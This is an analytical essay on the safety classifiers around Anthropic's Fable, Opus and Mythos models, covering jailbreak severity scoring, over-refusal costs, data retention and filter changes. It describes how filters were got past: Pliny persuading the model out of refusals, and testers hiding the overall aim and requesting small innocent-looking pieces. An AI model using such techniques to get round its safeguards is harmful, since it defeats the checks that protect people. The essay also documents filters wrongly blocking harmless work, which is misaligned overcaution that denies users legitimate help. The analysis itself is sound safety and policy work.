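A reviewer scores capability gain first. If the score is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0, "informational", and the review stops. Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores to get a level from low to critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

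Anthropic allows reviewers to raise the final level but not to lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is likely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it much worse. This rule prevents a company from lowering the level of an embarrassing result after scoring it. But the company still chooses the initial scores, and the capability gain score can end the review immediately.

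Discoverability is hard to score because it requires guessing what other people know. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports in confidence can score zero. If a criminal group has secretly found the same technique, that score is too low, and the company may not learn this until the group uses it.

In September Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Critical is the top level on the scale, so this doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated high, the next level down.

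### The jailbreak claimed at launch

Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous internet user known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny said the model had given useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots as evidence, along with what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it.

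Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused. Nearly all language models have this known weakness, and exploiting it leaves the separate classifiers running. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 hadn't written some of the outputs, and the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

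Part of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. In the post that introduced its severity scale, Anthropic defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, which include safety training. By that definition, persuading Fable 5 out of a refusal is a jailbreak. If it gave an attacker nothing new, it would be level 0 on the scale. The system prompt matters little here, since Anthropic publishes its own and doesn't count revealing one as a cybersecurity risk.

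The factual dispute is about whether Pliny's outputs could have helped an attacker. Screenshots are weak evidence, because a dangerous-looking answer may be wrong or easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic's denial rests on its own review of the outputs, and the company had a strong interest in the result. An outside expert could settle the question by examining the full outputs and checking which model wrote each one. On the evidence both sides made public, Pliny showed that Fable's refusals could be overcome but did not show that its classifiers could be.

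### Does a broader filter stop more misuse?

No published test shows that a broader filter is safer than a narrow one of equal quality, because none varies only the filter's breadth.

In the June results, Fable 5's filter covered more than Opus 4.8's, but it also used newly trained classifiers and guarded a different model. The fall from 56.6% to 5.4% is good evidence that the whole system was harder to attack, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic had already put a Fable-like filter on Opus 4.8 for the bug bounty. Running the automated attacker against that combination would have removed the difference between the models, though not between the classifiers.

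Fable 5.1 provides the closest comparison. Its filter lets anyone search source code for flaws, which Fable 5's filter often blocked, yet it was about as hard to attack. This weakly suggests that the extra blocking added little protection against the attacks in the test, but Anthropic had also changed the classifier and the model. The attacker's tasks covered things like ransomware, data theft and the exploitation of known flaws, so the test could not measure any harm from letting people search more freely for new ones.

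Trajectory Labs' work on Fable 5.1 is slight evidence for the opposite view. Anthropic examined ten sessions as possible breaks and found that, apart from the permitted repair, the model had supplied only material that its rules allow. A broader filter would probably have blocked some of that material, along with the same requests from ordinary programmers. Whether that would have prevented the four exploits depends on what the weaker model could have done alone.

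The August update to Fable 5's biology filter doesn't settle whether the filter stops misuse either, because Anthropic retrained the classifier while loosening the rules and quantified only the drop in blocks.

A direct test would use one model and one classifier, set first to a strict threshold and then to a looser one. The same attackers would spend equal time on each version, attempting tasks that both are meant to block. Each threshold would need its own runs, because attackers change their approach after being blocked. Testers would also run the same sample of harmless requests through both versions to count how many more the strict one wrongly blocks.

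Suppose the attacker succeeds in 10% of runs against the looser filter and 5% against the stricter one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the testers would need about 435 independent runs at each threshold. That would be very expensive with human red teams, but Anthropic's automated attacker could do it.

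## What blocked users do and what it costs

Testers can count the requests a filter blocks, but how much a wrong block hurts the company depends on what the user does next. The company loses almost nothing if the user accepts a slightly weaker answer, but a user who loses a night's work may switch to another provider, and the company may never learn why.

| What the user does | Cost to the user | What the company can see |
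|---|---|---|
| Accepts the weaker answer | Some quality | A fallback |
| Finds that an automated job has stopped | Hours of work, and a rerun | A refusal, but not the failed job |
| Rewords the request | Minutes, sometimes many tries | Repeated attempts that can look like an attack |
| Moves that kind of task to another model | Setting up and checking a second tool | Fewer requests on the subject |
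| Cancels | The model's help with everything else | A cancellation, often with no reason |
| Stays but trusts the model less | Time spent checking good answers | Nothing |

Rewording a blocked message often can't help, because the text that set off the filter may be somewhere else, such as in an attached file. According to Anthropic's help page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats.

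The effects in the lower rows of the table are the hardest to measure. A tester can find false positives by sending harmless prompts, but measuring the loss of customers requires knowing what people would have done without the block. Cancellation figures don't include a lab that moves its biology work to another company but keeps paying Anthropic for everything else, or a firm that reads the complaints and never signs up. No company appears to have published how many customers its filter drove away. Anthropic's August announcement gave the fall in biology fallbacks, but not how many biologists had left or come back.

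### Complaints since June

Security researchers were among the first to object. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes several complaining online in the week of the release, including IBM's Valentina Palmiotti. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), which the advisory firm Forrester wrote for its business clients, predicted that the first document most security teams shared would be a list of "prompts that bypass fallbacks in Fable 5". If that is right, wrong blocks give honest staff a reason to look for jailbreaks, and a list that circulates among defenders can also reach attackers.

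Ordinary users had trouble too. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a critic who thought Anthropic was making "a big bet on their brand" by expecting people to put up with refusals. The day after launch, Anthropic acknowledged to the outlet that it had made the safeguards too strict. When the classifier blocked a greeting, it might have reacted to something in the user's files or memory rather than the greeting itself.

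The clearest account of lost trust among developers came from the dispute over Fable's hidden limit on AI-development work. Ready (2026), who runs a small travel app and trained its search-ranking model himself, wrote in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that if Claude gave him bad advice about the model, he couldn't tell whether it was confused, his problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had intervened. The limit may never have affected his app, but he had no way to rule it out. Anthropic had already lost some goodwill earlier in the year, when, Goldman reported, developers complained about quiet changes to Claude Code that they said made it worse.

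AI researchers were the most vocal critics, while working biologists appear less often in the press coverage. Goldman quotes AI researchers, a policy expert and a business professor, but no working biologist. The best evidence that biologists suffered is that Anthropic expected the launch filter to frustrate them and that most biology questions were blocked in tests.

Complaints like these overstate the problem in some ways. People who post about a block have usually been blocked more often than the average customer, and many of the posts date from the first two days, before Anthropic made the hidden limit visible. The business professor Ethan Mollick didn't discuss the restrictions and found Fable better than nearly every other public model he had used.

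But complaints also miss people who don't know that anything happened, or who know and don't post about it. The Codex customer whose requests were being answered by an older OpenAI model found out only by turning on logging. A bank's security team may be unable to describe its work in public, and a biologist who goes back to Opus has little reason to announce it. We therefore can't use these posts to estimate what share of users leave.

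### Data retention as a second cost

Fable 5 also put off some businesses before the filter had blocked anything. Many companies buy AI services under zero data retention agreements, which bar the provider from keeping their prompts or the model's answers. According to Forrester, the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overrode these agreements, and customers could not opt out. Consumer subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

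Microsoft reacted to the new data retention rule within a day. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its verified test because of the same rule. These are the best documented cases of organisations limiting or refusing use of Fable 5, and neither involved a wrongly blocked request.

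Data retention causes problems for a business even if nobody misuses the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a company lets another firm hold its data, it has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Strict rules may also govern who can see certain material, such as privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention concerns* called Anthropic's retention policy a "big unforced error", especially because OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero retention. However, The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy* reports that OpenAI had introduced a policy much like Anthropic's replacement a month earlier.

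Anthropic announced that replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It had consulted more than 100 customers and spoken with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. So the concern was widespread among large firms, though these numbers don't measure how many had avoided Fable.

Under the new system, the customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud storage and encrypts them with its own keys. When automated monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team investigates. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the reports contain no prompts or answers, and Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. The system reached public beta in late November, with support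 for Microsoft's cloud still to come.

Anthropic charges nothing for it, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data, and the customer's staff have to read the reports. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers.

The change also has drawbacks for safety. Anthropic argues that it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse without storing data for a meaningful period, yet it gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. For those customers, it accepted weaker monitoring for some months in return for more use of the model. The finished system should work well when the customer is a victim, for example when someone steals its login details. It is less reassuring when the customer's management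 is behind the misuse, because the people investigating the report work for that management.

Letting customers hold their own data does nothing about wrong blocks. Anthropic says the new controls don't change how the model behaves, and one of its original reasons for keeping data was to find and reduce false positives. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't train classifiers on the data that customers now hold. Hospitals and drug companies are among the most likely to want this arrangement and to trigger the biology filter with their work. Anthropic may therefore learn very little about false positives from some of the customers it blocks most often.

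### What the spending figures show

The best public numbers come from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and software for managing their spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that about a month after launch, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of OpenAI tokens and 23% of spending on OpenAI models.

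Ramp blames the price. Its figures lend this some support, since they imply that a Fable token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models, while a Sol token cost slightly less than OpenAI's average. But the effects of price and filter are hard to separate, because customers pay extra for Fable to get better work than Opus does, and each fallback to Opus removes that advantage. A firm whose coding jobs often end up with Opus might call Fable too expensive, yet be willing to pay the same price for an unfiltered version.

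The low share also doesn't measure how many users left Fable. Willison relayed Ramp's breakdown of July spending, in which Opus 4.8 led Anthropic's models with 28%. Some Opus users may have left Fable because of the filter, others may never have tried Fable, and some Opus spending may have come from Fable's own fallbacks.

Too much else happened that summer to compare Fable's usage before and after any date:

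| Date | What changed | Effect on Fable's usage apart from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with Fable included in most paid plans | People try a new model |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic withdraws Fable after US export controls | No usage at all |
| 1 to 7 July | Fable returns, included for up to half of weekly limits | Subscribers have to ration it |
| After 7 July | Subscribers need usage credits | Use falls because it costs extra |
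| July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 | Some customers try a rival |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 | Some customers choose a newer Opus |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1, a lower price for typical work and interim zero retention | Use rises for several reasons at once |

Anthropic had planned to include Fable in subscriptions for two weeks. Because of the withdrawal, subscribers got about ten days, interrupted by a gap of more than two weeks. The cybersecurity classifier introduced with the July relaunch also flagged more harmless coding requests, just as Anthropic was limiting subscribers' use of the model. A fall in usage that month could have come from either the classifier or the limits.

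Anthropic's overall customer figures show no sign of a mass exit. The share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose from 34.4% in April (Ramp, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*) to 43.5% in July and 43.8% in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). Growth slowed sharply in those last two months, but OpenAI's slowed too, and Ramp describes a general slowdown. The measure is also too coarse to settle much, because a drug company that moved all its research to a competitor but kept one Claude subscription would still count as an Anthropic customer.

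### An invented attrition calculation

A rough estimate of the revenue a filter loses multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{revenue lost} = N \times b \times q \times R$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $b$ the average number of wrong blocks per user, $q$ the chance that a block makes someone leave, and $R$ the revenue from one user. A hypothetical company has a million users who each pay $300 a year. Each user gets an average of 0.5 wrong blocks a month, and each block has a 0.2% chance of making the user leave. The company therefore loses 1,000 users a month, and each month's losses reduce its annual revenue by $300,000.

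A company can count its users, its revenue and, with some effort, the wrong blocks, but it has to guess the chance that a user leaves after a wrong block. Each month's departures would reduce yearly revenue by $30,000 if that chance is 0.02%, and by $3 million if it is 2%. With a range that wide, a company can't yet use the formula to tell whether attrition is a minor or a serious problem.

The average also doesn't show which users leave. Suppose all 500,000 monthly blocks fall on 20,000 specialists, 25 each. About 980 of them leave in the first month, nearly as many users as when the blocks are spread evenly. But if each remaining specialist keeps getting 25 blocks a month, 45% of the specialists will be gone within a year, compared with about 1% of all users when the blocks are spread evenly. If each specialist pays $3,000 a year instead of $300, the revenue lost from the first month's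 departures is also almost ten times as large.

Assuming that users are equally likely to leave after each block is a simplification. Some people will quit after the first block, while others learn which subjects to take elsewhere and are rarely blocked again. A user who leaves Fable for Opus still pays Anthropic, so the company loses only part of the revenue.

### Isolating the filter's effect

The next time Anthropic loosens a filter, it could measure how many customers cancel because of filtering. It would give the new version to a random half of its customer accounts immediately and to the rest eight weeks later, keeping the model, price and retention rules the same for everyone. Whole organisations should switch together, because colleagues share tools and complaints. If 4.5% of the early group and 5% of the late group cancel each month, the looser filter probably explains the difference.

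The company should identify the specialists by the work they did before the filter existed, for example on an older Opus model. If it looked for biologists in current Fable traffic, it would miss those who had already given up.

Reliably detecting a fall in the cancellation rate from 5% to 4.5% takes about 28,000 accounts in each group. If specialists are 2% of customers and the company analyzes all customers together, the same effect shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point, and each group would need more than 70 million accounts. A company could easily see no change in its overall cancellation rate and conclude that the filter drives nobody away. Spending on the filtered subjects would probably show an effect sooner, since people change what they use a model for more readily than they cancel.

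Another method would measure the effect of a single block. A request that scores just above the threshold is nearly identical to one that scores just below it, but only the first gets blocked. Comparing the share of users on each side of the threshold who are still active a month later would give an estimate of $q$, at least for borderline requests.

The biology update of 7 August gives outsiders one reasonable opportunity to test whether the filter affects spending. It unblocked some clinical work more than three weeks before the price and retention rules changed. Ramp, or anyone with similar data, could check whether clinics' spending on Fable rose more than law firms' after 7 August. Biotechnology companies would be a useful third group because the update left most of their work blocked. If their spending rose as much as the clinics', something other than the filter probably caused the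 increase.

### Where departing users go

Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's at launch, so nearly everyone who left it because of a block moved to something with looser filters. This may do no harm if the user is honest. Anthropic still monitors users who switch to Opus 4.8, and that model is less dangerous than Fable if misused.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A company that hosts such a model can add a filter, but users who run it themselves can remove any filter, and nobody else sees their traffic. Part of Fable's ability is already available this way. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, was among the weaker models that reproduced what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5. Defenders and attackers who need only that much lose little by switching to such a model.

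Ramp's data show no sign of a rush toward open models. In August, 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI used platforms that offer open models, up from 6.1% in July, and some of those businesses were using the platforms for closed models. Ramp concluded that companies were mostly saving money by choosing cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But its data cover only businesses that pay for AI, so they would not include a lone researcher or a criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home.

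Losing honest users can also make filtering harder. Suppose a model receives 1,000 security requests a day, ten of them harmful. If wrong blocks drive away half of the honest users and none of the attackers, the harmful share rises from 1% to about 2%. A company that sets its threshold by expected harm would then have a reason to block more of the remaining requests, which would drive away more honest users. Meanwhile, its count of wrong blocks would fall by about half.

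The attackers might leave first. If they move to a less capable model, the filter has prevented some harm even though they continue their attacks. If they find a model that suits them just as well, the company will record less misuse, but the number of attacks will stay the same.

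## Tightening and loosening the filter after launch

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic called the new safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said it aimed to reduce false positives as it updated them. It hoped to narrow all the classifiers, including the very broad one for biology and chemistry, as soon as possible. Anthropic set no numerical target or date, so checking its progress means looking at what it changed.

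| Date (2026) | Model | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Fable 5 | Hidden limit on AI-development work becomes visible | Tighter, by Anthropic's own forecast |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | New cybersecurity classifier | Tighter |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | Nearly the same cybersecurity rules as Fable 5, but users may look for flaws in source code | Looser than Fable 5 |
| 7 August | Fable 5 | New biology rules and a retrained classifier | Looser |
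| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Users may look for flaws in source code; fewer blocks on defensive work | Looser |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Same subjects filtered; wider vetted access to Mythos | Unclear for the public filter |

For the first eight weeks, then, Fable's filters only got stricter.

### The June withdrawal and the July classifier

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the export controls of 12 June. Anthropic says the controls came after the government learned of the report by the Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit.

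This would understandably alarm officials. Anthropic had just announced that the underlying model had the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world and that the filters made it fit for public release. Three days later, outsiders had got it to do something the filters were meant to stop. Governments also had no agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak was, as Anthropic later pointed out.

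Anthropic replied that weaker models could produce everything the researchers had obtained, and described the episode as routine defensive work that fell inside Fable's safety margin.

An official could still have worried about what someone with worse intentions could get with the same trick. But Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the filter the government had reacted to was already good. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter article about the episode, also questions whether the concerns about Fable 5's cyber abilities were well founded, and says the Amazon example reflected poorly on the team's knowledge of what AI models can do.

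The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. It therefore approved the version with fewer filters first, for users it could name. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who used the model as about what it could do.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic said the reported technique still worked in fewer than 1% of cases, and that the answers in those cases wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. Users noticed the extra blocks on harmless coding. According to paddo, the model's weights were the same but a classifier was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, and the community swore that the model had come back dumber. The July drop in Mercor's software-engineering score for Fable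 fits that explanation.

By Anthropic's own account, then, it tightened the filter to block something harmless. Under the earlier threshold calculation, there is little reason to block an answer that other models would also give. A cautious engineer might still have wanted to block the bypass in case it could also be used to get harmful answers. But Anthropic also had a model that nobody could use and a government to satisfy, and visibly blocking the reported bypass helped with both. Companies can therefore tighten a filter because a bypass has become public, even when the bypass does no damage.

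The episode may also have changed when Anthropic tightens its filters. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards so officials can test both before a broad release. If officials find a weakness, Anthropic can tighten the filter before launch, and users will have no earlier version to compare it with.

### The August biology update

Anthropic had blocked the most in biology, and it loosened that filter first. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then retrained the classifier on new examples made from the revised constitution.

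In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, mainly benefiting people with everyday health questions or coursework. The filter still sent professional research requests to a weaker model, but by August that model was Opus 5, an improvement on Opus 4.8.

Anthropic left professional biology to vetted access because skilled people in offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes could pass off a dangerous task as ordinary research. It cited the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain such programmes.

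By September, an Anthropic help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, whereas in June Fable 5 had blocked almost everything in the subject. But if the page uses the system card's narrower definition of a false positive, a virologist could have every request sent to Opus 5 without any of them counting as false positives.

### Source code, from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1

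Anthropic first loosened its cybersecurity rules on a different model, Opus 5. According to the system card for Opus 5, released in July, the model had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone could use it to look for flaws in source code. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, relayed Anthropic's claim that the classifiers would trigger 85% less often, a figure unrelated to the 85% for biology two weeks later. On a test called FrontierBench, the share of tasks that triggered them dropped from 42% to 5%. Mowshowitz asked why Anthropic couldn't apply the improvement to Fable too.

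It partly did so on 1 September, when Fable 5.1 got the same rule on source code. When the rule appeared on Opus 5, Mowshowitz had noticed that it had the odd side effect of favouring companies that share only compiled binaries. The rule still blocks searches for flaws in binaries, so outsiders can't use the public model to find flaws in those companies' products, whether they want to exploit them or report them.

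Results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 help explain why the company began allowing this kind of work but not exploit writing. In a test on 228 open-source projects, each model had to find a vulnerability in up-to-date software and then develop it as far as it could towards an attack.

| Model, without cybersecurity filters | Trials in which it found a flaw | Targets on which it took full control |
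|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

All three models were about equally good at finding flaws. After Anthropic let the public use Opus 5 to find them, blocking that work on Fable mostly inconvenienced people who didn't want to switch models. The Mythos models were still much better at turning a flaw into an attack. On a separate test of Firefox exploits, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Fable 5.1's filter continued to block requests to develop exploits.

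Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, reports Anthropic's figure of about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The figure covers only that product, in which most people are probably writing ordinary software. Anthropic says on a help page that Fable 5.1 can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks "but users should expect high ...". On the hard attack tasks in the system card, the classifiers fired so consistently that Anthropic considered Fable 5.1's performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

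Fable 5.1 got a stricter filter than Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the underlying model was better at cyber work, and said it would keep working on robustness and false positives. For biology, it kept the safeguards it had used on Fable 5.

### Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's filters

It is less clear whether the public filter became looser or tighter in November. Anthropic kept cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2 and pointed security teams and biomedical researchers to its recently expanded vetting programmes. The product page describes looser safeguards only for people who apply. On the same page, Anthropic says that many cybersecurity and biology queries still go to weaker models, but it gives no rate of interventions.

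One pair of scores hints that the filter now hinders scientists little on at least some work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was larger, at 5.1 points, but it came from a different benchmark, so comparing the two gaps doesn't show a trend. The Terminal-Bench-Science tasks may also avoid the subjects that the filter covers.

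It is harder to tell whether OpenAI also loosened its filter. Between February and June it changed what happens after a flag, replacing Codex's automatic switch to an older model with a pause, but that doesn't show whether flags became rarer. Mowshowitz observed in July that the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, never triggered on FrontierBench, while those on Opus 5 still triggered on 5% of tasks. OpenAI's filter was therefore probably looser than Anthropic's for that sort of work, but a single comparison can't establish that it had become looser over time.

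### What the cuts add up to

An 85% cut in biology fallbacks is not an 85% cut in all fallbacks. If the old total rate is $T$, biology makes up a share $s$ of it, and the update removes a fraction $c$ of the biology part, the new total is

$$T(1 - s\,c)$$

If fallbacks started at the launch ceiling of 5% of sessions and biology accounted for half of them, the new total would be 5% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.85), or about 2.9%. It would be about 4.2% if biology accounted for a fifth, and 1.6% if it accounted for four fifths. Anthropic hasn't given the share, so any of these could be right.

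The July tightening complicates this further. Suppose the other half of the launch rate came entirely from cybersecurity, the new classifier raised that half by 50%, and Fable 5.1 later cut it by 60%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no session sets off both filters and that people keep asking for the same things.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in June | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
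| After the July classifier | 2.5% | 3.75% | 6.25% |
| After the August update | 0.4% | 3.75% | 4.1% |
| Fable 5.1, if the 60% cut is from July's level | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Fable 5.1, if the 60% cut is from June's level | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

On the first reading of the September figure, a programmer would see only 40% fewer cybersecurity flags than at launch, because part of the cut reversed the July tightening. A company that tightens a filter before loosening it can report a larger improvement than one that never tightened it.

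Interventions per session and sessions with an intervention are also different measures. If a long coding session used to set off the filter five times and now sets it off twice, interventions have fallen by 60%, but the session still counts as interrupted. An agent that switches to the weaker model after the first flag and stays there would benefit only if that flag also came later in the session.

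### Telling the causes apart

A filter can block less often because the company has trained a better classifier, rewritten the rules to allow more, or raised the threshold for blocking. When rival models catch up, the company has a reason to loosen the rules or raise the threshold.

A hypothetical test can separate these, using 1,000 routine coding requests, 100 harmless searches for flaws in source code, and 100 attempts to build a working attack. The old rules block the harmless searches by design.

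| What happened | Routine requests blocked | Searches blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Better classifier, same rules | 10 | 90 | 95 |
| New rules that allow searches | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Higher threshold, same classifier | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Rivals catch up, filter untouched | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Each of the three changes to the filter cuts the number of harmless requests blocked from 190 to 100, so a press release could describe any of them as 47% fewer false positives. They differ in which requests they unblock. A better classifier unblocks work that the rules were always meant to allow. New rules allow one more kind of work and leave the rest unchanged. A higher threshold lets through some requests of every kind, including attacks, and blocks nothing that was previously allowed.

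The last row looks the same as the first, so testing the filter can't show whether rivals have caught up. Their progress would appear in other models' scores on the blocked tasks before the company loosened anything. If that progress drives the loosening, filters should loosen in each subject as other models catch up, and stay strict where the restricted model is still ahead.

Anthropic's August update combined new rules with a retrained classifier. Most of the 85% probably came from the rules, since the launch filter had deliberately blocked nearly all biology. But a rule that allows questions about symptoms and blocks questions about toxicology is usable only if the classifier can tell them apart, which required better training.

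September's changes are easier to categorize. Anthropic changed a rule to let people search source code. The drop in blocks on secure coding and incident response seems to have come from better training, because Anthropic had always classed that work as benign. A higher threshold is a less likely explanation for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic said it had chosen a wide margin. But outsiders can't rule out a higher threshold, since the company hasn't published the figure and a retrained classifier needs a new one.

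The evidence that rival models' abilities affect Anthropic's filters is mixed. Source-code searches fit this pattern well, although the model that had caught up was Anthropic's own Opus 5. The July classifier contradicts it, because Anthropic started blocking something that every model it tested could already do. Other models' abilities seem to influence where Anthropic relaxes a filter when it has time to plan, but they seem to matter much less when it is under pressure.

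### Do fewer interventions mean weaker protection?

Kelly argues on a vendor's blog that whoever runs the coding agent is now responsible for the screening that Anthropic stopped doing on Fable 5.1. The vendor has an interest in that conclusion, but the concern is reasonable, because a filter that steps in less often might miss attacks it used to catch.

In the hypothetical test, whether loosening the filter reduces protection depends on how it is done. A better classifier leaves protection unchanged. New rules reduce it if the work they newly allow helps attackers. Only a higher threshold reliably reduces protection to some degree.

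In Anthropic's own results, Sonnet 5's filter blocked fewer purely defensive sessions than Fable 5.1's, but it also missed some of the searches for flaws in compiled binaries that Anthropic wants to block. Comparing the two filters only on false positives would therefore favor Sonnet 5's, even though it missed more. Sonnet 5 is a smaller, less capable model, so a looser filter may be acceptable for it.

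Fable 5.1 does better. It scored perfectly on harmful examples and resisted the automated attacker, which is evidence against a large loss of protection. Because the test is saturated, a small loss could have gone undetected.

Catching slightly fewer harmful requests can be worth accepting, depending on the traffic. Mowshowitz called the Opus 5 change a great trade for anyone who "can live with 99% instead of 100%". Suppose those are the shares of harmful requests caught, and that 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones. The looser filter then misses one more. If wrong blocks drop from 42% to 5%, as on FrontierBench, it wrongly blocks about 3.7 million fewer requests. If they drop from 5% to 0.75%, it wrongly blocks about 425,000 fewer. Someone who thinks one miss is as bad as a million wrong blocks should accept the first change and refuse the second, even though both cut wrong blocks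 by more than four fifths.

The new rule on source code raises a separate problem because the tests treat searching code for flaws as permitted. If an attacker used Fable 5.1 to find a flaw and another model to exploit it, the tests would never count that as a failure of the filter. In Trajectory Labs' September tests, the people who got furthest hid the target and the overall aim from Fable 5.1 and asked it for small, innocent-looking pieces. The filter blocked them when they stated the aim. Counting misses against the current rules will therefore understate what a patient attacker can collect, by an amount that depends on how much the rules allow.

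### Does each stronger model start again with a wide filter?

The dated record might show a cycle in which a company launches a strong model behind a broad filter, relaxes the filter over some months, and then replaces the model with a stronger one behind another broad filter. Users would see repeated announcements of fewer false positives but never get the newest abilities for the work the filters restrict.

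Some of the evidence fits the idea that safeguards broaden as models get stronger. Opus 4.8 had narrower cybersecurity safeguards than Fable 5, but Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, has nearly all of Fable 5's coverage. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company set Opus 5's safeguards to match the model's gains in capability. The wider margin on Fable 5.1 follows the same logic.

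But the filter improvements carried over from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Although Fable 5.1 was more capable, it blocked less defensive work at launch than Fable 5 had at its own launch, and Anthropic didn't return to blocking nearly all biology.

Opus 5.5, the newer Opus model, is an awkward case for the idea that stronger models always get wider filters. Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5.2 includes three tests of abilities in the filtered subjects:

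| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Protein binder design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

On all three, Opus 5.5 without its filters beat Mythos 5.1, the model that had needed vetted access in September. If Anthropic set a filter's width by what the model can do, Opus 5.5's should be at least as wide as Fable 5.1's. Yet the company says it blocks or passes down only "a narrow set of higher-risk requests" on Opus 5 and 5.5. Perhaps its classifiers had improved enough to need less margin. Or perhaps Anthropic sets the width by how far a model is ahead of all other available models, in which case the newest Fable will always have the broadest filter and users will gradually get access to older abilities. "Narrow" is also Anthropic's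 own description, and the Opus 5 rules covered nearly everything that Fable 5's did.

A filter can also put legitimate users at a greater disadvantage without changing. Flagged cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and still do, while the stronger model has gone from Fable 5 to 5.1 to 5.2. Anthropic has a good reason to keep an older model there, since a stronger one might give attackers the help that the filter is meant to block. But with each new Fable, a security engineer whose request is flagged gets an answer further below what the newest model could give her.

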